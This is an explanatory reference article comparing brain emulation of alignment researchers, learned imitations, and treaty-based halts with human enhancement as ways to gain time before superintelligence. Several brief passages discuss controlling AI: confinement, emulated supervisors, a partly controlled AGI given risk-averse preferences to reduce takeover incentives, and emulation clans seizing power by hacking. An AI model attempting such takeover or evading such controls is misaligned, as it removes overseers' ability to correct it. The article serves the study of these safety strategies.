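# Emulating human researchers compared with other ways to buy time before superintelligence

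## What it means to buy time, and how to count it

Writers on AI safety who hope to buy time do not all mean the same thing by it. They all want alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend or would endorse, to be finished before anyone builds superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some propose using whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, which is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think, learn and behave as that person would. Emulation does not yet exist for humans, but they propose to copy researchers this way and run the copies fast, so that years of work fit into a short stretch of calendar time. Others favour a long halt by treaty, during which people with enhanced intelligence would take up the problem. Still others would have developers slow down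 near the frontier and leave most of the research to AI systems.

### Why time might run short

The common worry is that superintelligence will arrive before the research needed to make it safe is done. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, describes this problem using two quantities. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The danger is that a developer's frontier will go beyond its safety range, so a safe route to superintelligence requires someone to extend the range that far and every developer to stay within its own range in the meantime. Carlsmith does not settle how far the range extends now. If alignment is easy, it may already extend far and extra time would be worth little, but he finds it "disturbingly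 plausible" that the problem is extremely hard.

An older survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), collects reasons to expect a shortage of time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. In a "hard takeoff", such a system gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. This could happen in several ways. Computing power might accumulate before the software exists, so that the first working program could run at once in thousands or millions of copies. Machines might design faster hardware and then use it to design the next generation sooner. Or a system might design a more intelligent successor, which would then do the same.

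A small early speedup in AI development would be poor evidence that later speedups will also be small. When AI systems take over parts of the work, the share left to humans limits the speed. Halving that share at most doubles the speed, which may look harmless, but cutting it to one per cent could make the work about a hundred times as fast. Some of this automation has already happened. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

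Alignment research may be hard to speed up. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a suggestion that just one approach, teaching an AI system to learn human values, may need contributions from economists, mathematicians and philosophers as well as AI researchers. They add that some of the problems may need solutions well before AGI exists. They also point out that somebody has to ensure that nearly all AGI systems are safe, not just one, or that the unsafe ones cannot do considerable harm.

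### Emulations, halts, slowdowns and leads

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) distinguishes an emulation, which copies the low-level functions that cause behaviour, from a simulation, which tries only to match the outward behaviour. The paper also assumes that the copy would go on living separately and that its own experiences would shape it. That assumption is essential if the copy is to work as a researcher. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a written dialogue between its organiser jacobjacob, the researcher known as davidad, Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart. One of its open questions concerns an emulation that, like the amnesic patient H.M., cannot form new memories, in this case because the software does not reproduce the way synapses change. Such a copy might hold a conversation, but it could hardly carry out a research project.

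*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists three fields that contribute to brain emulation: neural dynamics, which records brain activity; connectomics, which reconstructs brain structure; and computational neuroscience, which supplies the models. Work in these fields could also produce a partial brain emulation, which is a model, or the knowledge to build one, that reproduces some of what makes brains intelligent without reproducing any particular person.

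Carlsmith counts emulations as a form of human labour because a faithful copy inherits human motives along with human abilities. If the copying is too crude to preserve the motives, he counts the result as AI labour. Under his definition, a learned imitation, which is a model trained on a person's outputs or behaviour to predict what that person would do, is also AI labour because it isn't made by copying a brain.

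Here, a halt means an enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI, and a slowdown means continued development at a deliberately reduced pace. Real plans mix the two. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan in which developers continue to a chosen level of capability and only then pause. Its designers would accept some risk of losing control before the pause to have more time to make the handover to AI systems safe.

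A lead is the calendar time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. A developer with a six-month lead can pause for up to six months without being overtaken, and doesn't need anyone else's agreement to do so.

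How much calendar time to expect depends heavily on politics. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks plans by the political will they require. Strong international cooperation might give about ten years for safety work, and a determined United States government might secure one to three years. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. If the institutions involved barely care, a small team inside a company has almost no lead and works with whatever computing power it can get.

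### Two ways of buying time

"Buying time" can mean two things. One is delaying superintelligence, which gives everyone more years, including researchers. Halts and slowdowns do this. So would less consensual measures, such as a stand-off in which rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, a possibility Carlsmith lists.

The other operation fits more research into each calendar year without changing when superintelligence arrives. Researchers can become faster, more numerous or better. Salamon treats the first two as separate mechanisms. Moving a software mind to faster hardware speeds it up, and anyone with the hardware can copy it to make more. Biological brains can't be sped up or copied in these ways, so human enhancement, which raises people's intelligence by biological or other means, works only by making researchers better.

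*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* opens by classifying the options a little differently. It calls emulation a "third way", separate from slowing AI and making alignment researchers more productive, because emulation runs the researchers faster. The distinction is useful for understanding how each approach affects a researcher's thinking. But raising researchers' productivity and running them faster both get more research done before superintelligence arrives, without delaying its arrival.

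The operations can interfere with each other. One proposal for slowing AI, which Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute to Anthony Berglas, is to outlaw more powerful computer hardware. Berglas has since abandoned it as unworkable. Such a limit would also hold back emulations, since their number and speed depend on the computers available.

### A simple accounting

The bookkeeping below is this reference's own and comes from none of the works it cites. Calendar time is time as the outside world counts it until superintelligence arrives. Thinking time is time as the researchers experience it. The speed-up is the ratio of thinking time to calendar time for one emulated researcher, and for a biological human it equals 1. Then:

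thinking time per researcher = calendar time × speed-up

total labour = thinking time per researcher × number of researchers

Compare ten ordinary researchers who have ten years with ten emulations that have two years but run at five times human speed, and with a larger team of ordinary researchers that also has two years.

| Team | Researchers | Speed-up | Calendar time | Thinking time each | Total labour |
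|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researchers | 10 | 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 100 researcher-years |
| Emulations | 10 | 5 | 2 years | 10 years | 100 researcher-years |
| Larger ordinary team | 50 | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 100 researcher-years |

Although the totals are equal, individual researchers get different amounts of time. Each emulation, like each member of the first team, has ten years in which to learn a subject, follow a wrong idea to its end and start again. Each member of the large team has at most two. If alignment depends on long chains of thought in one person's mind, the emulations are much better placed than the large team. If it splits into many independent pieces, the difference may not matter.

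The emulations are also worse off than the first team because only two years pass outside their computers. A month-long experiment still takes a month, which feels like five months to the emulated researcher waiting for it. Lawmakers, regulators and treaty negotiators also get only two years. Amodei compares political institutions dealing with AI to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Sotala and Yampolskiy relay a similar concern from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that once some achievement makes the prospect of AGI evident to the public, AGI might arrive before diplomats could negotiate a treaty about it. A ten-year halt gives laboratories and parliaments the full ten years. People disagree about how much alignment research would gain from faster thinking alone.

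Separating the length of a lead from thinking time also helps in reading claims about emulation. Salamon imagines a country with a four-year lead whose emulations run a hundred or a thousand times faster than people, and says that at the higher speed the four years become four thousand. The lead is still four years, and the four thousand are thinking time. She was illustrating a mechanism, and whether hardware could ever support such speeds is a separate question. At a modest speed-up of 5, a company with one of Greenblatt's leads of two to nine months would give each emulated researcher between ten months and a little under four years of thinking time, if the emulations were ready on the first day.

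That proviso matters because the calendar time in the formula starts only when the emulations exist. Let superintelligence be H years away, let emulations arrive after A years, and let S be their speed-up. The emulations alone do as much work before superintelligence as an equally large biological team starting today if (H − A) × S = H, which gives A = H × (1 − 1/S). If superintelligence is ten years away and the speed-up is 5, the emulations have to arrive within eight years. A speed-up of 1,000 extends that deadline to just under ten years, and emulations that arrive after superintelligence add nothing to the count at any speed.

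The formula has no term for quality. A hundred researcher-years from people of exceptional ability may be worth more than a thousand from average researchers, or may solve a problem that average researchers would never solve, but nobody knows how to convert one into the other. The formula undervalues human enhancement most, because enhancement contributes only by improving quality. It also overvalues any plan that multiplies workers of doubtful reliability, since a hundred researcher-years of subtly wrong results would count in full.

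### Where the proposals fit

Emulating researchers speeds up their work and, through copying, increases their number, but it doesn't change the date superintelligence arrives. A long halt with human enhancement first adds calendar time and then improves the researchers. Automated alignment research, done mainly by AI systems that aren't copies of people, expands and speeds up the workforce much as emulation does. Its advocates usually pair it with a slowdown to give the AI researchers some calendar time to work in.

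Sotala and Yampolskiy earlier used a different criterion, classifying safeguards by whether they lie in society, in constraints placed around an AI system, or in the design of the system itself. Measures that buy time appear in all three categories. The societal proposals include regulation, abandoning AGI research, and enhancing human capabilities, which is where they place emulation. Confinement, which restricts an AI system's access to the outside world, is an external constraint that might gain time against weaker systems. The internal designs include the "AGI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans that would block dangerous technologies for a fixed period to give people more time, then hand over control to a more intelligent successor.

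Their discussion of emulation already considers both a team's speed and its lead over others. They write that an emulated research team would have considerable extra time to develop any of the other approaches. The team might also avoid trading safety for speed if it were among the first and enough subjective time passed before anyone else could run their own version. They conclude that emulation might buy some time but is probably not enough by itself. They support regulation despite its practical obstacles, and they do not consider giving up AGI research altogether viable.

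Carlsmith's scheme is closer to the two operations. Capability restraint, his term for the ability to steer and hold back AI development, moves the date. Safety progress extends the range of systems that developers can build safely. It depends on labour, which may come from today's people and AI systems, future AI systems, or enhanced humans, including emulations. The formula above leaves out his third factor, risk evaluation, which is the ability to tell how far the safety range extends and how close the frontier is to its edge. Without it, a developer could have a lot of time in reserve and not notice when to use it.

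He also describes "waystations", intermediate goals that make the rest of the journey easier. Examples include a global pause, access to enhanced human labour, and safe automated alignment researchers. Each leaves open where to go next, and they can come in different orders. As he understands the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, they want a global pause first and enhanced human researchers afterwards, with emulation as one possible form of enhancement. A narrow AI system built for scientific work might instead help to develop emulation, and AI labour might help governments to negotiate and monitor a pause.

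## The case for simulating human researchers first

The proposal to put emulations before AI predates today's AI systems. Anna Salamon presented her joint work with Carl Shulman in 2011 at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released the transcript in January 2014 (MIRI 2014). Her conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, mentions an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of whom thought that emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. The participants were not a neutral sample, so the poll is evidence of little beyond the idea's popularity among enthusiasts.

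Salamon and Shulman compared how well emulated and biological people would handle the arrival of AGI, which they expected to follow emulation unless research somehow stopped for good. They did not say that emulations would be safe in themselves.

### A known kind of mind, copied and sped up

Salamon argues that we can assume little about the goals of an AI built from scratch. Values differ widely even between animal species, and the range of values a machine might have seems much larger, so a designer who wants a powerful system to leave human life intact has to give it values from a very small part of that range. A faithful emulation, by contrast, starts with a particular person's goals. Salamon calls emulations a "relatively known quantity", but acknowledges the downside with a slide of marching soldiers.

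Psychologists already know a good deal about how people behave, so a project could also prepare before the first emulation exists. It could use that knowledge to choose whom to scan, and to design institutions where each emulation does best for itself by doing its job honestly. Nobody can prepare in this way for an AI whose design is still unknown.

Once a person is software, a project can save a copy of her at peak productivity and restart from it when the running version tires or its goals begin to shift. It can also test the same saved copy many times, changing one detail each time, and then give her only the roles in which she behaves predictably. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, and accepts that moral objections might prevent it.

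The economist Hanson (2016) points out in *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations or "ems", that copying also reduces the total time spent on training. If one emulation spends five subjective years mastering a branch of mathematics, a hundred copies can start work with that education. A hundred biological researchers would need five hundred person-years of study to reach the same point. Restarting an emulation loses some of this advantage, because a copy restored from last year's file lacks everything the running version has learned since. Restarts therefore suit short tasks better than long research projects, which need a copy that keeps running and will change over time.

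In Salamon's calculation, a four-year lead becomes four thousand years of thinking if the leading country reaches emulation first and has a lot of hardware. She sets the example in an arms race because rivals in a close race have a reason to drop safety work to move faster. A leader with thousands of years of thinking time could do the safety work and still finish ahead.

Hanson expects minds to become inflexible with experience, so successive researchers would divide those years among them. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he puts an em's useful career at perhaps a subjective century, which would give the leading country about forty careers. Each researcher would hand results on to a fresher mind, much as scholars do now. The century is a guess, since nobody has observed a human mind much older than 120.

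Hanson also estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If so, the hardware that runs one researcher at a thousand times human speed could instead run a thousand researchers at ordinary speed. Over four years, either arrangement gives four thousand researcher-years. A project could therefore choose between having more researchers and giving each one more time to think, whereas an employer of biological people can't give anyone more than a working lifetime. The project would choose speed for problems that need long chains of reasoning. Hanson imagines very fast individuals or small teams spending their subjective lifetimes on a single software system.

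Computers would also seem slower to emulated researchers. For an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person, a day-long computing job would last nearly three subjective years. Salamon counts this as an advantage. She cites a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so for them the minimum would stop falling, and they could keep better track of the AI programs they were testing. They could also do more thinking per unit of computing power, which she thinks would favour AI designs based on deep theoretical understanding over brute force. This is an advantage if alignment is mainly a theoretical problem, but if it depends on training large models and seeing what they do, the emulations would spend most of their time waiting for results.

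Speed and numbers would help with supervision too. An AI system that acts too quickly for a biological supervisor to follow might look slow to an emulated one, and a project could assign many copies of the emulated supervisor to watch it.

Salamon expects copies of one person to have fewer problems coordinating than strangers do. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman describes evolutionary pressures that favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A laboratory staffed by such a group would have few internal quarrels, but its members would be a formidable faction if they wanted power. Salamon also acknowledges that a single clan of copies might take over by economic means or by hacking.

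Copying might also reduce suspicion between groups. Hanson describes a sealed "safe" into which two parties each send a temporary copy of themselves. One copy can show the other its secrets, and only a single bit of information leaves the safe. A government could use this to learn whether its inspector would be satisfied with a rival's secret project, without learning the secrets. It would have to trust both the safe and the rival's hardware.

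### Two transitions instead of one

Salamon concedes that emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so a world with emulations leads either to AGI or to a lasting end to research. Competition might also erode the values that made emulations attractive, because employers could engineer useful skills separately from the rest of a person. But she considers the present unstable too, since it can lead to totalitarianism, human extinction, or a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly and repeatedly improves itself. She thinks a detour through emulation probably improves the odds of a good outcome.

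She is least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. One reason for hope is that emulation may need less theory than AI. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch what the program does and try to write a new one that behaves the same way, or write an emulator that makes the new computer imitate the old one and run the original program without understanding it. Emulating brains this way, Hanson says, needs cheap computers, detailed scans and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that emulation would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He also expects cruder, distorted copies to arrive before faithful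 ones, and work on emulation to contribute to brain-inspired AI before either kind of copy exists.

Bostrom's fuller assessment is in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace goes through it in *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book. Bostrom takes up three supposed advantages of emulations and finds each of them weaker than it looks:

- People understand how human minds perform. They know much less about how modified emulations would behave, though, and designers could build an AI specifically to be understandable.
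- Emulations would inherit human values. Preserving those values may take a more faithful copy than economically useful work does, and human nature may not be a desirable template anyway.
- The takeoff might be slower, perhaps because emulations would be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. That would help with control, but it would also make it likelier that several powers share the outcome, which Bostrom thinks is bad.

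Grace doubts the last advantage for a different reason. She sees unusual grounds to expect abrupt progress in emulation, so it might arrive no more slowly than AI.

The larger difficulty with building emulations first is that the world has to survive two transitions, the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI. Bostrom thinks the second should be less explosive than it would be today, because emulations would already be numerous and fast compared with the new AI. Controlling an AI is probably easier when its controllers are closer to it in ability. The leading emulation project would also have a longer lead, and might be able to develop AI with little disturbance from rivals.

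A little arithmetic shows how much safer the second transition has to be. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if AI arrives in a world without emulations. Let e be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and q the chance when AI arrives after them. Emulation first is safer if

(1 − e) × (1 − q) > 1 − p.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30 per cent. Then q has to be below about 22 per cent if e is 10 per cent, and below 12.5 per cent if e is 20 per cent. If e, the risk from the arrival of emulations, equals p, even a perfectly safe second transition brings no gain. The inequality assumes that emulations arrive first, and leaves out the possibility that an attempt at emulation produces brain-inspired AI instead.

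Bostrom concludes, in Grace's summary, that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition but that the total effect of two transitions is unclear. Promoting emulation looks better to someone who doubts that biological humans can solve the control problem, and so expects a high p. It also looks better to someone who worries less about brain-inspired AI, a second transition or a world of several competing powers. He adds that the case is stronger if emulation and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time, presumably because promoting emulation can change which comes first only if the two are close.

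### How short an emulation era could be

Hanson estimates the length of the interval between the two transitions by comparing the forager, farming and industrial eras. He finds that each grew faster than the one before, while a similar total number of people lived in each. If the pattern holds, he expects the economy of the next era to double in less than a month and the era to last "a year or two". He expects ems to run typically at about a thousand times human speed, so a typical em would live through one or two thousand subjective years in that time. His blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint* says that ems may experience millennia during an era this short. He doesn't claim to know what comes afterwards.

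This is an extrapolation from three eras, and the dates could be badly wrong. But if they are roughly right, emulated researchers might have longer than the whole history of modern science to prepare for AI in the time it takes a parliament of biological humans to pass one budget. A four-year lead of the kind Salamon describes would last longer than the entire emulation era.

Hanson's book describes a likely society, not a safety plan. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, where people make copies to fill paying jobs and wages fall close to the cost of the hardware. Most of those millennia would go into whatever work customers paid for. Using them for alignment would require someone to fund the research and protect it from competitors who used their computing power for something more profitable. That is much easier for the single leading project in Salamon's example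 than for one firm among thousands in Hanson's economy.

Hanson also assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability, leaving a substantial period of demand for em labour. He based this on the rate of progress he saw then. The assumption looks much weaker now that, by Amodei's account, AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. If AI is close to human level when the first emulation runs, that period could be shorter than Hanson expected, or might not happen at all.

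### The revival of 2023

Interest in the idea continued after Bostrom's book. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* records a 2019 workshop at which the emulation organisation's founder, Randal Koene, interviewed Anders Sandberg, Jaan Tallinn and Ben Goertzel on the subject. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, drew new attention to the idea in 2023 with what he called a concrete plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

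*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents uploading human researchers as a "third way" to buy time. In it, jacobjacob compares the plan to Superalignment, OpenAI's proposal to build an automated alignment scientist. Both would produce fast digital researchers, but there might be better reason to trust one that began as a human than one that began as a language model. The plan's appeal therefore depends on the copy preserving the person's motives as well as her skills.

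The plan begins with small pieces of living neural tissue, such as organoids, which are clusters of human brain cells grown in a laboratory. Researchers would record an organoid's activity, then slice it, image it in detail and try to reproduce the recorded activity from the images alone. With enough examples, a machine-learning system could learn to turn still images of neural tissue into equations for how the tissue behaves. Researchers would then scan a whole human brain and use the trained system to build a simulation from the scan. davidad estimated that the microscopes for the scan would cost about $120 billion.

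Davidad thinks a scan can leave out most of the brain's chemistry because people react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse far. The processing must therefore take place in the membranes and synapses, so a scan that captured these, including the proteins in the membranes, should capture the thinking. Several commenters objected that research takes minutes, days and months, and that learning physically changes the brain over such periods.

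One participant in the discussion tested the objection by imagining a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who is copied on the way into the exam. Even if the copy couldn't change its synapses, it might still do well. Another commenter replied that the medallist had done most of the relevant learning in the preceding weeks and months. Similarly, a copy of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't build new knowledge on old would still know a great deal of string theory, but it couldn't write groundbreaking papers as Witten does.

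Davidad, whose plan revived the idea, replied that the known methods would probably produce uploads with this limitation. He said they might be enough if "factored cognition" is true, but he was very uncertain about that. Factored cognition is the idea that people can split difficult thinking into many small tasks that need no long-term memory of one another. He thought that even uploads without the limitation would not save the world, which was partly why he had stopped pursuing uploading. Another commenter also doubted that faster alignment researchers would be enough, but hoped that people could then upgrade the uploads.

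### Using a limited AI to make the emulations

At the end of her talk, Salamon raises the possibility that if emulation is too slow to beat AI, a less capable, partly controlled AGI might help people build emulations. The emulations would then build a more sophisticated AGI. She leaves the details to a companion talk, listed by MIRI as *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*. The title suggests one way partial control might work. An AI that strongly prefers a guaranteed, modest reward to a gamble on a large one has less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to do the job it is offered.

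*Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version that doesn't need AGI. AI systems more capable than GPT-4 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, but still short of AGI, might speed up science and engineering. People could use the faster research to develop a brain-like superintelligence before AGI arrives. How much this helps depends partly on whether progress towards AGI is slow and smooth, because the limited systems must be available for long enough to do the work.

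Whether such a period would be long enough depends on which jobs AI can take over early. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* includes a ranking:

1. The conversion of raw brain images into wiring diagrams, which AI began to speed up substantially in 2017.
2. The modelling of how a nervous system behaves, given its wiring.
3. Microscopes that choose where to direct their beams so as to get more information from less exposure.
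4. The engineering of the microscopes and of the machines that prepare and slice the tissue.
5. The management of manufacturing, including planning, costs, repairs and replacements.

According to the ranking, an AI able to do the last of these would need abilities close to those of a superintelligence that can maintain a fleet of robots without human help. Scientific judgement is another obstacle. When a simulation disagrees with an experiment, AI assistants could check the simulator, the scan and the biological data much faster than people can. But if all three are sound, somebody still has to work out what the model is missing.

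So the limited-AI route needs a period when AI can greatly speed up work on emulation but is still weak enough, or well enough controlled, not to be dangerous. People could do the jobs at the bottom of the list while AI did the rest, but those jobs would then limit how fast the work could go. Waiting for an AI that can do every job would mean waiting for roughly the kind of system that the emulations were supposed to help make safe.

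### Learning to imitate a researcher

A learned imitation would avoid the scan. Developers could build it with ordinary machine learning, and could still run it quickly and in many copies. But it would learn only from examples of a researcher's behaviour, and would have to infer what she would do in new situations.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a halfway case, a large model trained to predict neural activity instead of text. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI thought it might be feasible if someone could collect enough good recordings. She worried that such a model might match the brain's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in situations it had not seen. Another participant in the discussion agreed. Neural recordings reveal more than words do about the process that produces behaviour, but the model still has to guess how a pattern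 continues. With a sufficiently complete scan of the brain's physical structure, one could in principle deduce what the brain would do next. This difference matters a great deal for a plan to simulate researchers, because research on a new problem is by definition a situation without past examples.

Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* gives the most detailed defence of the learned route here. Wyeth credits Michael Cohen with advocating the same general direction, and reports that Cohen and Marcus Hutter have argued that imitation learning is probably existentially safe, meaning that it would not cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The intuition is that training pushes an imitator to do what the person would do, so if training succeeds and the person would not try to seize power, the imitator will not try either. This requires the imitation to stay accurate outside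 its training data, and Wyeth notes that Cohen and colleagues are more pessimistic about that in a follow-up paper. Wyeth suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is unsafe by default, and claims only that some safe method should exist.

Wyeth starts by arguing that if a scanned copy of a person ran faster than the original and still cared about her interests, it would show that a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. He thinks near-perfect alignment is possible for some people and not for others, and that it would tend to weaken as the two became less alike. He also suspects that no other kind of system could be perfectly aligned with a person, because any system that served her well enough would end up containing an emulation of her. He bases much of this on introspection,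 including his expectation that he and his own copy would treat each other well, and he knows of no airtight mathematical argument either way.

If nobody can scan a person's brain, a program could still learn to emulate her gradually by observing her. Wyeth has to answer an argument he attributes to Yudkowsky, that an actor who can predict what you will do must be smarter than you. The argument rests on the difference between producing behaviour and predicting it. A simulated person who might write any one of a million equally likely sentences produces one of them in a single run. To estimate the probability of one particular sentence by counting, an observer would have to run the simulation millions of times. Training usually scores an imitator on the probabilities it assigns, so the imitator has to learn prediction, the harder task. Training might therefore produce a powerful reasoner that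 predicts the person well without resembling her, and nobody could count on it to behave like her in new situations.

Wyeth finds a way around this in the same argument. If a person's next action is fully determined by what the model knows, one run of an accurate simulation is also a perfect prediction, and a cleverer predictor gains nothing. His proposal tries to get close to that condition:

1. Record the person's actions together with detailed neural and other bodily data. Control her surroundings so carefully that the model needs to predict only her and never the outside world.
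2. Train a new model from scratch to predict her actions from these data. Wyeth warns strongly against adapting a large existing model, which might begin with abilities far beyond hers.
3. Supply increasingly outdated neural data as training goes on. With fresh data the model could simply read off a decision she had already made. With older data it has to work out how she reaches one.
4. Run the finished imitation faster as more computing power becomes available.

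Wyeth calls controlling the researcher's surroundings the biggest obstacle, and does not know how difficult it would be in practice. The proposal also assumes that a model can learn a person's reasoning from signals that instruments can record, and will keep reasoning like that person when it faces new problems. For a researcher, this has to hold over years of further learning, so Wyeth says the method needs a good theory of how models generalise while they keep learning. The outdated recordings help only with decisions the researcher made, so they cannot show what she would conclude after another ten years of work on alignment.

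Even a successful imitation would probably be less capable for its cost than an ordinary AI system trained with fewer precautions. Wyeth guesses that this disadvantage, often called an alignment tax, would grow as systems became more powerful. He suggests that imitations could deal with this disadvantage if they worked a hundred times faster than people and if governments or developers paused the more dangerous kinds of AI research.

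The AI company Conjecture used the term "cognitive emulation" for a different proposal. Its systems would reason in human-like steps that people can follow and check, without copying a brain or imitating a particular person. Their designers would keep their abilities within known limits, close to the human range. A user would rely on inspecting the system's reasoning and on its limits, whereas the user of a brain emulation relies on the motives of the person it came from. The proposal assumes that engineers can get valuable research from steps that people understand, without leaving the hardest parts to an opaque model, and that developers will accept the limits while their competitors build systems without them. In Carlsmith's terms, such a system would be AI labour because it inherits nobody's motives.

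## The case for a long halt and for enhancing human researchers

Emulations and learned imitations help only if they are ready before someone builds superintelligence. Other writers think nobody should stake human survival on winning that race. They would halt the development of superintelligence by treaty, for decades if necessary, and use the time to produce better human researchers.

### Why the race would have to stop first

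Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the book's online supplement, they write that alignment does not look unsolvable to them. They worry that people are not intelligent enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works.

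Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves into thinking they could turn lead into gold, even though thinking so ought to feel different from knowing how. Modern scientists also cling to favourite theories until experiments repeatedly contradict them. Science can still progress because people survive most mistakes and can correct them, but a mistake about the first superintelligence might leave nobody alive to do so. Researchers would have to reach the right answer from little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity long before anyone could compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares think this ability is rare even among the best scientists.

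If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, running today's researchers faster may not be enough. An emulated alchemist with a thousand years to think might just become more attached to his theory. They also doubt that AI can do the work, since a system able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. They hope that many enhanced researchers, given years or decades, might solve a problem that is otherwise out of reach, but they don't expect even enhanced humans to win a race.

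A second argument for a halt requires less confidence that alignment is hard. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Governments demand strict precautions against far smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power. Someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed could therefore still support a halt, if the halt's own risks and drawbacks are smaller.

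A halt by one country would not last long enough to matter much. Scher and colleagues of MIRI's Technical Governance Team estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They have therefore drafted an agreement intended to bind everyone.

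### What the draft agreement would restrict

The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council. Active decisions would need both countries' consent. A technical body would run the inspections and could adjust the limits, subject to either country's veto.

The main limits apply to the total computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs.

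| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts below the level leading developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by then between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. The technical body could also make exceptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities than their training computation, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

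Enforcing these limits requires knowing where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a facility declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Countries would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate their clusters. A secret cluster of exactly 16 H100s could pass the reporting threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level.

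Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared sites were doing. They might install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use or rerun a declared job to see whether the results match. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much higher bandwidth than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

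New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce them. For existing chips, Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s but are unsure whether they can locate those with 1,000. Clusters of fewer than 100 may be very difficult to find.

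### Restricting research, and enforcing the ban

Limits on computation alone would not restrain AI capability for long. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five more years of research, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would match one that uses about 240 times as much computation today. Sudden advances are also possible. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of average progress.

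The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. It does not restrict narrow applications such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues also want the power to restrict other routes to superintelligence, such as brain-inspired AI and connectomics, if these start to look promising. A government that wanted to develop emulations during the halt might need an exemption for some of the work.

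To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice than a large project.

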